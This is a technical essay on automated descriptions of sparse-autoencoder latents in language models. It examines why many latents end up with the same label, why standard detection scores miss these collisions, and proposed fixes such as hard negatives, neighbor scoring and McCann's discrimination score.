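Most of the largest clusters in McCann's corpus concern singular and plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied latents of this kind in Pythia 70M, one of the two models in that corpus. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog ...". They copied a latent's value from one sentence into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for singular verbs.

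Researchers found "bundles" of latents that behaved almost identically. Two plural-noun latents in the first layer, 134 and 829, had nearly the same influence on later latents in every circuit the researchers mapped. Two latents in the last layer that promote plural verbs, 966 and 993, were active together in all contexts. The researchers suspect their autoencoders split what should have been single latents.

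Solinsky and Pakhomov measure a latent's activity as the dot product of the model's activation with the latent's decoder direction, instead of using the encoder's output. Two latents with nearly parallel decoder directions therefore get nearly the same value on every token, even if the encoder would make them fire in different places. The determiner latents from Pythia-160M might look like a bundle too under this measure. So the results are better evidence that the latents in a bundle have the same effect than that they fire on the same texts.

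Other plural-noun latents clearly respond to different words. Three examples come from a dictionary for the model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any further processing. Latent 108 responds most to words for people, such as "teachers" and "farmers", latent 1173 to words for objects, such as "balloons" and "lamps", and latent 365 to words about art, religion and learning, such as "poems" and "churches".

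All three latents affect verbs similarly. In sentences with a relative clause, changing any one of them from its plural value to its singular value moved the model's verb preference 53% to 55% of the way from plural to singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov list eight such latents for these sentences, and their separate effects add up to 3.6 times the full difference, so the effects must overlap heavily.

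If the 101 latents labeled "plural nouns" are similar, the cluster is probably a mixture. Some may be near-copies, for which a shared description is correct. Others may fire on different nouns but have the same effect on verbs. The annotators recorded part of this variation by labeling other latents "plural animate nouns" or "plural inanimate nouns", a split similar to the one between people and objects in Pythia's embeddings. McCann quotes notes on other differences that the label "plural nouns" omits. For example, one latent is active in multiple languages, and another fires mainly on objects of prepositions.

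Some latents in the cluster may also fire on plural nouns without affecting verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that in Pythia 70M, more latents are active on plural nouns than change the verb when altered. The description "plural nouns" would hide whether a latent affects the verb, which matters most to someone studying verb agreement.

The cluster also spans many layers. McCann treats latents in different layers as distinct, but Solinsky and Pakhomov think the model's layers share some of what these latents represent. They argue that certain verb latents in the fifth and sixth layers belong to the model's output vocabulary, because they act directly on the vectors that select the next token. If a model passes information about number from one layer to the next, an autoencoder at each layer could learn its own latent for that information, and the same description could be correct for all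 of them.

None of this shows how many of the 101 latents are near-copies. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their own autoencoders, so their latents don't correspond directly to those in the corpus. Finding out would require measuring when the original latents fire and what effects they have.

### What gets lost in labeling

Even when two latents differ in a way that is easy to put into words, the explainer may not mention it. One reason is that the explainer usually receives examples from one latent at a time. It can find what those examples have in common, but it can't tell which details would set the latent apart from the rest of the dictionary. (Some newer prompts add neighbors for this reason.)

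Large dictionaries can have many latents for closely related things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They list the five latents that fire most strongly on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge":

- one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- one for the word "bridge" in several languages
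- one for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
- one for the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges
- one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

These descriptions are all different, so similar latents don't have to end up with the same one. But the differences are much easier to notice with all five side by side. An explainer given examples from only one latent might well describe it only as "references to bridges".

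Some latents are also easier to understand as part of a group. In a LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe several latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. Latent 12257 fires in all of these phrases, while latent 15441 fires most strongly in "some of" and latent 12649 in "all of". The last two fire together in phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of", and their relative strength tracks the quantity. Clarke and colleagues found that such latents still mostly make sense individually. However, an explainer given mixed examples could describe any of the three as "the word 'of' in expressions of quantity", which leaves out how they work together.

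The examples leave out some context. Paulo and colleagues expect their short excerpts to work poorly for latents that depend on longer passages. If two latents fire on the same words in different kinds of documents, short excerpts may not show which kind of document each word came from.

The excerpts also show where a latent fires but not how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts on which it fires have no simple pattern, and its description had a detection score of only 0.6. An explainer may describe such a latent vaguely, and a vague description is likely to fit other latents too.

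The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that examples where a latent fires most strongly often led to concise, specific descriptions that missed its weaker firings. Sampling from every tenth of the latent's range of firing strength could lead to descriptions too broad to be meaningful. Sampling randomly from a wider set of examples led to descriptions that covered more of the latent's behavior but sometimes captured its strongest examples less well.

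The Golden Gate Bridge latent shows how the choice of examples could give two latents the same description. Its strongest firings are almost all on references to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues report weaker firings on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. An explainer shown only the strongest examples would probably write "the Golden Gate Bridge". An explainer shown examples from the whole range might write "famous landmarks", which would also fit the landmark latent in the same dictionary.

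Using only the strongest examples has the opposite risk of hiding differences among the weaker ones. Suppose two latents both fire most strongly on "thousands of people", but one fires weakly on other large numbers and the other on other words for groups. Their strongest examples would look the same, so the explainer would have no reason to describe them differently. Neither way of sampling will prevent all duplicate descriptions.

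Finally, prompts usually call for short descriptions. The relabeling prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes ten documents on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not. The explainer must be "as specific as possible", but must also make the label "a concise phrase". The explainer also writes a longer sentence, so anyone who reads only the label misses the extra detail.

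The tendency to reuse familiar phrases is probably a bigger cause of shared descriptions than the number of phrases available. McCann argues that collisions are built into short labels because there are far fewer of them than there are latents. A small set of labels does limit how well latents can be told apart, since $k$ different descriptions can give at most $\log_2 k$ bits about which latent is meant. If an explainer used only 10,000 stock phrases for a million latents, the average cluster would have at least 100 latents. But short labels don't have to be so few. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a billion three-word sequences, and even if only one in a hundred made sense, there would be ten million possible labels.

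Zhang and Wang tested whether longer descriptions are more accurate, using 2,240 latents from 28 autoencoders. They raised the word limit in the prompt from 15 to 30 and then to 60. The explainer often didn't keep to the limit, and the average length rose from 23 words to 29 and then 35. A judge used each description to rank three texts by how strongly the latent fired on them. It got the whole order right 57.3% of the time with the shortest descriptions and 60.2% with the longest, which is a small improvement. The test didn't involve texts from other latents, so it can't show whether the extra words made collisions less common.

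### When is a shared description correct?

To judge whether two latents should share a description, researchers need to compare when the latents fire and how they affect the model's output. They can measure firing overlap on a large sample of text. Effects are harder to compare because two common ways of measuring them can give very different results.

One method is to remove each latent's contribution wherever it fires and compare the resulting changes in the output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the similarity between two latents under this method is approximately

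$$s(i,j) = \rho(i,j)\,\cos(J d_i,\, J d_j)$$

where $\rho(i,j)$ is how similarly the latents fire, from 0 to 1, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder directions. The matrix $J$ converts a small change in the activation into a change in the output. The formula assumes that $J$ is the same for every text, though a similar upper limit holds when it varies.

This method can't detect a shared effect in latents that never fire together. Their $\rho$ is 0, so their similarity is 0 regardless of their decoder directions. If all firings were equally strong, $\rho$ for the determiner latents would be $7/\sqrt{316 \times 57}$, or about 0.05, so removing them would make them look almost unrelated.

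The alternative is to add each latent's decoder direction to the same activations, as Zhang and Wang did. This measures the direction's effect on the output separately from when the latent fires. Cosine similarity between decoder directions can't replace this experiment, because even perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output, as Suvorikova and colleagues show.

The table below sorts pairs of latents by whether their firing and their effects match. Real pairs won't always fit neatly. A third of Zhang and Wang's aligned pairs overlap only partly, so researchers need to state their cutoffs. They should also test effects on many prompts and output words, since two latents may have the same effect on "aim" but differ elsewhere. Better descriptions can help distinguish two latents unless both their firing and their effects are the same.

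| | Same effect on the output | Different effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Same firing | The shared description is correct, because the latents are near-copies. Evidence: high firing overlap, and similar output changes when researchers add each decoder direction. Possible example: plural-noun latents 134 and 829. | The description may be correct about the texts but hides a difference in what the latents do. Evidence: high firing overlap, but different output changes. Possible example: two latents that fire on the same plural nouns, only one of which affects verbs. |
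| Different firing | The description may be correct about the effect but hides a difference in when the latents fire. Evidence: low firing overlap, but similar output changes. Example: the latents for "the" and possessives, if both had the description "determiners". | The description hides both differences and is too general. Evidence: low firing overlap and different output changes. Possible example: the Golden Gate Bridge and landmark latents, if both had the description "famous landmarks". |

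## Why do standard explanation scores miss collisions?

In the usual detection test, a judge must separate a latent's texts from randomly chosen ones. The random texts rarely include any from other latents with the same description, so the judge seldom has to tell those latents' texts apart, which is the task that would expose a collision.

### Why random texts are too easy

Suppose a latent fires on 1 text in 10,000. Its description is accurate but broad, and fits 1 text in 100, including every text on which the latent fires. Suppose also that the judge applies the description perfectly.

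Out of 10,000 texts, the latent fires on one and the judge accepts 100. The judge correctly accepts the one firing text. Of the other 9,999, it wrongly accepts 99 and correctly rejects 9,900. Balanced accuracy, a common way to score descriptions, is the average of the two success rates:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{9900}{9999}\right) \approx 0.995$$

Precision is the share of the texts the description accepts that make the latent fire. Here it is 1%, yet the description gets a nearly perfect score.

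These numbers are realistic. Paulo and colleagues estimated that each latent fires on less than 0.01% of the relevant texts. They tested each description on 100 firing texts and 100 non-firing texts. In this example, an average of only one of the 100 non-firing texts would fit the broad description, and more than a third of the time none would.

A description that fits 1 text in 100 could apply to a hundred such latents, each firing on its own 1 text in 10,000. If all of them had that description, each would score 0.995. The table shows results for smaller clusters, again assuming a perfect judge and latents that never fire on the same text.

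| Latents sharing the description | Precision | Balanced accuracy | Chance that 100 random negatives include a text from another latent in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.99995 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.99955 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99505 | 63% |

Differences this small would be indistinguishable from noise. If a judge is right about 74% of the time on 200 texts, the standard error of its score is about 0.03, six times the penalty for sharing a description with 99 other latents. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that detection scores for Pythia-160M had an intraclass correlation of 0.18 across different draws of examples (1 is perfect agreement, and below 0.5 counts as poor).

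Standard scores miss collisions partly because of the metric they use. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) took correct labels for units in vision and language models and added about as many false positives as there were true positives. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of firing texts that the description fits), fell by more than 0.001 for 99.8% of the units. Balanced accuracy fell by that much for only 54%. Its drop was detectable on units that fire often but shrank toward zero on rarer ones. In the example above, the F1 score across all texts would be about 0.02.

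Switching to F1 doesn't help if half of the test texts are still firing texts. In a sample of 100 firing texts and 100 random ones, the broad description would have a precision of about 99%, because the sample makes firing texts thousands of times more common than they really are. Sampling texts in their natural proportions would fix this, but finding 100 firing texts would take about a million texts. Scoring them would cost about $59 per latent at the price Paulo and colleagues give for detection with Llama 70B ($588 for 100,000 latents with 100 texts each).

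In 2024, EleutherAI called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision". This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), because latents become sparser and more specific.

### What McCann's proposition proves

McCann argues that the problem is built into detection scoring, and offers a proof. Let $f$ and $g$ be two latents with the same description that fire on exactly the same texts in a test set $T$. Then for any score $S$ that depends only on the description and on which texts the latent fires on,

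$$S(f, E(f), T) = S(g, E(g), T)$$

The proof takes one line: both latents give the score the same inputs, so the result must be the same.

The proposition is correct, but it covers much less than McCann's introduction suggests. The introduction presents the result as if a shared description were enough, but the proposition also requires the latents to fire identically. If two latents fire on the same texts, no score based on those texts could distinguish them, however well the negatives were chosen. The proposition therefore applies best to near-copies, where the collision matters least.

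McCann acknowledges that the condition is strong, but argues that latents with the same label usually fire in similar ways, since an expert would otherwise have labeled them differently. That may often be true, but Pythia 70M has separate plural-noun latents for people and for objects, which is a reason for doubt.

The condition also depends on the test. Suppose one latent fires on opening quotation marks and another on the numbers that follow them. If both fire in exactly the same excerpts, detection would treat them as identical. Fuzzing could still give them different scores because it marks individual tokens.

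When latents fire on different texts, the proof no longer applies, and the choice of negatives determines whether a score can detect the collision. Take the two latents labeled "names of months", one for dates of birth and one for court filings. With random negatives, the first latent's description scores close to 1. Now replace a share $h$ of the negatives with court filings on which the second latent fires. The description fits all of these, so a perfect judge wrongly accepts them, and the score becomes approximately

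$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{h}{2}$$

The score falls to 0.75 when half of the negatives are court filings and to 0.5, no better than chance, when all of them are. The description, the judge and the scoring formula do not change. Detection scoring can therefore expose this kind of collision if it uses hard negatives, which are texts that closely resemble the ones the latent fires on but do not make it fire.

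There is some evidence that harder negatives are better at exposing wrong descriptions. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found this when they chose negative sentences for their similarity to sentences that made the latent fire. But similar sentences don't necessarily come from neighboring latents, so their method tests whether a description is too broad without showing which other latents it fits.

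### Does optimizing for the score make descriptions generic?

McCann also expects that if developers select or train explainers for high detection scores, the explainers will tend to produce generic phrases that are true of a whole cluster. This applies Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. McCann did not test this prediction.

With random negatives, a description that fits a hundred times too many texts can still score 0.995, while one that misses half of the firing texts scores at most 0.75. So an explainer that is unsure how far a latent's range extends would score better by guessing too broadly.

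Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fits this pattern. An explainer that saw only the latent's strongest examples wrote a description about buffers, as in something that separates or protects. An explainer that saw examples from the whole range added "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The narrower description scored 0.74 on detection, and the broader one scored 0.93. But covering more of a latent's behavior doesn't have to make its description generic. The broader description here is also more distinctive, since few other latents are likely to fire on both buffer zones and the TV show Buffy the Vampire Slayer.

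Very vague descriptions can also score badly. For a latent that fires on food, often leftovers, one explainer wrote that its tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession". This description scored 0.54 on detection, while one about food scored 0.89. The vague description presumably fits many random texts, and each one it fits counts as a mistake. Descriptions therefore score well when they fit every text the latent fires on but few random texts. "References to bridges" would meet both conditions and could still fit several latents.

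McCann's main example, the description "plural nouns", probably wouldn't score well on detection, because a large share of 32-token excerpts contain a plural noun. If 80% did, even a perfect judge would give the description a detection score of only about 0.6. McCann imagines a score of 0.95, which is more plausible for fuzzing, where the judge only has to decide whether the marked tokens are plural nouns.

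The choice of score also affects which descriptions an explainer learns to favor. He et al. trained an explainer with a different reward. Another language model wrote texts to match each candidate description, and the reward was the latent's highest activation on any of those texts. They then paired higher-reward descriptions with lower-reward ones and trained the explainer to prefer the former.

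The trained explainer's descriptions were more specific in the published examples. For one Gemma 2 9B latent, Neuronpedia's description was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The trained explainer's description instead covered the Dart programming language, its core library and several related terms. A text written from Neuronpedia's description didn't make the latent fire, while one written from the new description made it fire strongly.

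This is evidence against a general claim that optimization makes descriptions generic, but not against the narrower claim about detection. Under He and colleagues' reward, a vague description scores poorly because the texts written from it may not activate the latent at all. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated texts favor descriptions that are too specific, which is the opposite of balanced accuracy's bias. He and colleagues' reward includes no check for collisions either, so two latents that both respond to Dart code could get the same description.

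Most existing descriptions have been under little of this pressure, but that could change, since Paulo and colleagues suggest using scores to train explainers.

A fairly simple test of McCann's claim would be to have an explainer write ten descriptions for each latent in a dictionary, then compare the collision rate when researchers choose the description with the highest detection score with the rate when they choose one at random. If the claim is right, choosing by detection score should increase collisions. If the rate stayed the same or fell, that would be evidence against the claim. If using hard negatives reversed the increase, that would be strong evidence for it.

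### High scores without reading the description

A high score may not even show that the judge needed the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents in GPT-2 Small and found that the number of marked tokens in an excerpt often reveals the answer.

This happens because the code marks the two kinds of excerpt differently. In a firing excerpt, it marks only tokens where the latent reaches at least 30% of its peak strength in that excerpt. In each of the other excerpts, it marks as many tokens as the latent fires on in the average firing excerpt, rounded up, and this average includes tokens where the latent fires weakly. Firing excerpts therefore have 1.9 marks on average, while the others have 3.6.

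Chen wrote a rule that answers yes whenever the number of marks in an excerpt differs from the number used for non-firing excerpts. The rule uses neither the description nor the text, yet its balanced accuracy is 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges in the stored tests.

The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because Chen gives the rule the number of marks on non-firing excerpts. A version without this information outputs yes for every excerpt with fewer marks than the maximum in its test. It scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, against 0.844 for the judges. On a much smaller set of tests for Gemma 2 2B, its advantage was too uncertain to show that it was better. Chen also had to reconstruct the marks from the code, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them.

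The judges could have counted marks, but Llama 3.1 70B apparently didn't. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but this judge's score changed by only 0.001. Easy negatives therefore remain the better explanation for why the scores miss collisions.

According to Chen, the result shows that we can learn little about a description from the level of its score, but not that published orderings of latents or dictionaries are wrong. For one pair of Gemma dictionaries, removing the cues changed the gap between their scores by 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03. Chen also tested whether another cue, the position of the strongest firing, reorders latents, and found no clear harm. However, that test also failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted, so it could have missed a real effect.

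Other studies also suggest that a score's level is hard to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and often got fuzzing scores similar to those for trained models, particularly with larger models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines are competitive with fully trained autoencoders on four common metrics. The descriptions in these studies may be accurate, since a latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe even in an untrained model. But a high average score doesn't show that the latents are meaningful, let alone that their descriptions distinguish them.

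### Two controls for every score

A score is much more informative when compared with two others from the same test, with the same texts and judge. For one, the judge gets a shuffled description, which belongs to a random latent, and for the other it gets a neighbor's description.

The shuffled description shows what score is possible without relevant information. If it scores as well as the real one, the result must come from cues in the test or from the judge's habits. Paulo and colleagues' descriptions pass this control, since randomly assigned ones scored close to chance. Chen ran a similar check with Jev, a commercial model, on excerpts without the position cue. Jev predicted how strongly each latent fired on each token. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.331 on average when it saw the real description and at 0.013 when it saw a shuffled one. Chen recommends also reporting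 the best score that a rule can get without the description.

A colliding description can easily pass the shuffled control. "Names of months" will score far better on texts full of months than a random description about web development, no matter how many latents share it. The control rules out scores unrelated to the description, but not scores that reflect only a topic several latents share.

Scoring the latent with its neighbor's description tests that second possibility. If the neighbor's description scores as well as the latent's own, the score is no evidence that the description belongs to this latent rather than its neighbor. When the two descriptions are identical, the test is unnecessary because swapping them changes nothing. If the latents fire on the same texts, a tie is the correct result.

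The swap has to go in both directions. Suppose the latent for dates of birth keeps the description "names of months", but its neighbor now has the better description "names of months in court filings". With a perfect judge and random negatives, the scores would be approximately:

| Texts used in the test | "names of months" | "names of months in court filings" |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of birth | 1.0 | 0.5 |
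| Court filings | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The dates-of-birth latent's description, "names of months", easily wins on that latent's own texts, so it looks distinctive. Only the test on court filings shows that it fits both latents, because there it ties with the court-filings latent's description. The tie appears in the court-filings latent's test even though that latent has the more specific description. A tie therefore shows that a pair of descriptions has a problem, but not which of the two is too broad. Finding that out requires using each latent's texts as negatives for the other.

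## How can one test whether a description singles out its own latent?

EleutherAI tried using neighbors' texts as negatives in July 2024 and called the method neighbor scoring. For each latent, the group found the ten latents with the most similar decoder directions and took the texts on which these neighbors fired most strongly. These texts replaced the random negatives in the detection test, so the judge had to use the latent's description to tell its texts from its neighbors'. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance and rose again as the neighbors got more distant.

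Taken at face value, this means the descriptions were almost useless for telling a latent from its closest neighbors. But similar latents often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI had not filtered out those cases, so it left the result in an appendix.

### When a negative is not a negative

Suppose the target latent fires on the names of bridges, and its neighbor fires on landmarks in San Francisco. The sentence "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937" makes both fire. Neighbor scoring treats it as a negative because it came from the neighbor's list, so a judge loses a point for correctly predicting that the target fires.

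A short calculation shows how much damage this can do. Let $B$ be the balanced accuracy with random negatives, and let $c$ be the share of supposed negatives on which the target actually fires. If the judge handles the remaining negatives as well as it handles random texts, the new balanced accuracy is

$$B' = 0.5 + (1 - c)(B - 0.5)$$

A score of 0.8 drops to 0.65 if the target fires on half of the negatives. It drops to 0.5 only if the target fires on all of them, or on somewhat fewer if the neighbors' strongest texts fit the description unusually well. Unless targets fired extremely often on their neighbors' texts, some of the drop in EleutherAI's test must have come from descriptions that also fit those texts.

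The amount of co-firing seems to vary a lot. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a median firing correlation of at most 0.03 between latents and their nearest neighbors by decoder cosine. The comparison covered latents that reappeared when training was repeated with a different random start. But in Zhang and Wang's autoencoders, about 30% of the pairs with closely aligned decoders fired mostly on the same tokens. Both studies compare firing token by token, while a judge in a detection test reads whole excerpts. Two latents that fire on different words of a sentence share no tokens, but both fire in any excerpt that contains the whole sentence, so researchers need to measure co-firing on excerpts of the length the judge will read.

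One fix is to keep only the neighbor texts on which the target does not fire. Delisle and Tan (2026) did this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* for dictionaries from eight language models. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, each wrote one-sentence descriptions and judged the other's. The explainer and the judge saw texts from separate articles. For each target latent, the judge saw up to 50 texts on which it fired and up to 50 negatives. The negatives were either random or texts on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fired and the target did not.

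Their measure is AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a higher score to a random firing text than to a random negative. Chance is 0.5. These are the averages over the eight models, with 100 randomly chosen latents from each:

| | Random negatives | Neighbors' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains, Mistral judges | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral explains, Qwen judges | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With co-firing texts excluded, the judges kept about two-thirds of their advantage over chance. This result is much better for descriptions than EleutherAI's, and it held in every model, with scores between 0.64 and 0.71 on the neighbors' texts.

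The two experiments are hard to compare, though. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries are small, with about 3,000 latents for GPT-2, while the GPT-2 dictionary in EleutherAI's post has about 131,000. Neighbors in a small dictionary are probably less alike and easier to tell apart. An average over 100 latents also can't show which pairs of latents the descriptions fail to distinguish. A score of 0.68 could mean that every description is mediocre, or that some separate their latents from neighbors very well and others not at all.

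Scores also depend on which latents are tested and which models explain and judge them. Delisle and Tan also tested the 100 latents in each dictionary whose removal did the most damage to the model. In GPT-2, most of the highest-ranked ones only help to rebuild a single dominant direction in the activations. Their descriptions scored 0.41 on neighbors' texts when Qwen wrote them and Mistral judged them, which is worse than guessing. When the two models swapped roles, the score was 0.63.

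Other researchers choose hard negatives by meaning instead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), a study of a close relative of sparse autoencoders, joins all of a latent's texts into one string and looks for the non-firing texts with the most similar embeddings. EleutherAI's software library now has a similar option, according to its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, and Ma and colleagues choose negatives on the same principle. Choosing negatives this way avoids the co-firing problem, since the target latent never fires on them, but they need not come from any particular neighbor. A low score therefore shows that a description is too broad, but not which other latent it also fits. Some studies still use random negatives, including *DECODE* (2026), which examines how automatic descriptions fail.

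### How well can examples separate two latents?

A judge may fail to separate two latents because the description is poor or because the latents can't be separated. A test that uses no descriptions helps to tell these cases apart. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024) describe such a test, the sort eval, in *Circuits Updates*. They developed it at Anthropic, partly because dictionaries contain clusters of closely related latents that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts.

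The judge receives the texts on which latent 1 fires most strongly, with the top tokens and their firing strengths, and the same for latent 2. It also receives one new text and has to decide which latent is more likely to fire on it. The judge is instructed to reason step by step and finish with an answer of 1 or 2, making its best guess if unsure. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The published comparison of autoencoder designs used random pairs, with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as the judge. Random pairs are a poor test for collisions because two random latents from a dictionary of about 260,000 will usually concern different things, such as months and Dart code. Researchers need to run the test on neighboring latents to learn anything about a collision cluster.

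Used that way, the sort evaluation gives a practical upper limit on how well descriptions can distinguish latents. If a judge can't separate two latents after studying a page of examples from each, a short phrase is unlikely to do better. A description could still exceed this limit, because the explainer may have seen more examples than the judge, and a good description can point out a difference that is easy to miss in a list of excerpts. A stronger judge or longer excerpts could also raise the limit.

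Some evidence suggests that examples carry information that descriptions leave out. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activate a latent and had it write similar ones. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the latent to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it. After reading samples, they suspected that some descriptions were too general. They do not report the size of the effect.

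The same study also suggests why the ceiling may be low for some pairs. A latent often fails to fire on texts that closely resemble those it usually fires on. In a dictionary of a million latents, 82 of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores fired on at most half of the new texts. If two such latents split similar texts between them arbitrarily, no description will predict which one fires.

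*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related test that checks one latent at a time. The judge sees five excerpts. Four activate the target latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not the target. The judge has to find the intruder and would be right 20% of the time by chance. People were right 65% of the time on average over 56 latents, and scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time. A ceiling measured with a judge that weak would depend more on the judge's ability than on the latents.

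### McCann's discrimination score

McCann proposes a score that compares a latent with specific neighbors and removes the co-firing texts from both sides. For a latent $f$ with description $E(f)$, it works as follows:

1. Record which latents fire on each text in a reference corpus.
2. Find the $k$ latents whose firing has the highest Jaccard overlap with that of $f$. These form the discrimination set.
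3. For each neighbor $g$ in the set, draw $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $f$ fires on $t^+$ but $g$ does not, and $g$ fires on $t^-$ but $f$ does not.
4. Give the judge the description and one text at a time, and have it estimate the probability that the described latent fires.
5. Count a pair as correct if $t^+$ gets the higher probability.

The discrimination score is the share of correct pairs, averaged over the neighbors:

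$$S_{disc} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{w_i}{m}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of neighbor $i$'s $m$ pairs in which the judge gives $t^+$ a strictly higher probability than $t^-$.

As an invented example, take the latent for months in dates of birth, now with the better description "names of months in dates of birth". Let its two neighbors be a latent for months in court filings and a latent for years of birth, with four pairs of texts for each. The judge gets all four pairs right for the court filings. For the years of birth, its probabilities are 0.9 against 0.2, 0.8 against 0.3, 0.9 against 0.4, and 0.6 against 0.7. The last pair is wrong, perhaps because the target's text abbreviates the month. The score is

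$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.875$$

McCann did not run the score with a judge, and no later run seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Meng and colleagues cite McCann's point that descriptions may not discriminate enough, but they evaluate their explainer by whether its descriptions agree with Neuronpedia's. That measure can't reveal collisions, because if Neuronpedia has the same vague description for two latents, an explainer gets full credit for repeating it for both. Delisle and Tan's experiment comes closest to testing McCann's idea, although they do not use the score.

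### Ties, nested latents and missing neighbors

The formula counts ties as incorrect. McCann expects a description that fits both latents to score about 0.5, which is right if the judge's probabilities differ slightly from text to text, so that each text in a pair is equally likely to get the higher one. But if the judge gives "plural nouns" a probability of 0.95 on every text with a plural noun, every pair is a tie and the score is 0. A judge that only answers yes or no would produce ties very often.

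Giving half a point for a tie fixes this. It also makes the score easier to understand. Suppose a yes-or-no judge accepts a share $r$ of the target's texts and a share $q$ of a neighbor's texts. With half points for ties, the score against that neighbor is

$$\frac{1 + r - q}{2}$$

This is the formula for balanced accuracy, so with this kind of judge, McCann's score is a detection score whose negatives come from a neighboring latent. It is a cleaner version of neighbor scoring because it excludes texts on which both latents fire.

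Some pairs of latents have no valid texts. If one latent fires only where another also fires, the first never fires alone, so $t^+$ doesn't exist. In 15.3% of Zhang and Wang's pairs with closely aligned decoders, one latent fired mostly within the other's range.

Near-copies cause a milder version of the same problem. If two latents each fire on $n$ texts and have a Jaccard overlap of $J$, each fires without the other on

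$$n\,\frac{1 - J}{1 + J}$$

texts. With 100 texts each and an overlap of 0.8, only 11 are left. These are likely to be borderline cases in which one latent fires weakly and the other just misses, so they say little about what either latent usually does. McCann's method picks the neighbors with the highest overlap, which makes such shortages more likely.

For nested latents, a one-sided test is still possible. Suppose a Golden Gate Bridge latent fires only on texts that also activate a landmark latent. Using any texts about the bridge as positives and texts about other landmarks as negatives shows whether the bridge latent's description is narrow enough. There is no equivalent test for the landmark latent's description, because that latent fires on all of these texts and a broad description of it is correct.

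A more serious drawback of Jaccard overlap is that it can leave out the neighbors that matter most. The two latents for month names never fire on the same token, so neither would be in the other's discrimination set. The description "names of months" could score high for both, because the judge would never have to compare them. Counting overlap by excerpt would help only if dates of birth and court filings sometimes appeared close together.

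The simplest way to find collisions is to search the descriptions, and any latent with the same description as the target should be in its discrimination set. Decoder cosine, which Zhang and Wang argue is the right measure for finding redundant latents, would also catch many colliding pairs. But it misses pairs whose decoder directions are far apart, such as the web development and database latents that He and colleagues found.

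Averaging over neighbors can hide a collision. If a description separates its latent perfectly from seven neighbors and not at all from the eighth, its average score is $(7 \times 1 + 0.5)/8$, or about 0.94. The lowest score for any single neighbor is more useful for finding collisions.

A high discrimination score is also not enough by itself. The description "dates of birth" would separate the first month latent from the one for court filings without mentioning months, so McCann recommends using the score alongside detection.

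### Dividing by the size of the cluster

McCann also proposes a cheaper correction, which divides a latent's detection score by the number of latents with exactly the same description:

$$S_{adj}(f, E(f)) = \frac{S_{det}(f, E(f))}{|C_E(f)|}$$

Anyone with a list of descriptions and detection scores can compute this collision-adjusted score without new judge calls. The factor $1/|C_E(f)|$, averaged over a dictionary, equals the share of latents that a reader could name correctly from the descriptions alone (32.5% in McCann's corpus).

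But the adjusted score is very easy to defeat. If an explainer changes "plural nouns" to "nouns in the plural" for one latent, that latent's cluster size falls from 101 to 1 and its score rises by a factor of 101, even though readers learn nothing new. Adding each latent's index number to its description would remove the penalty for the entire dictionary.

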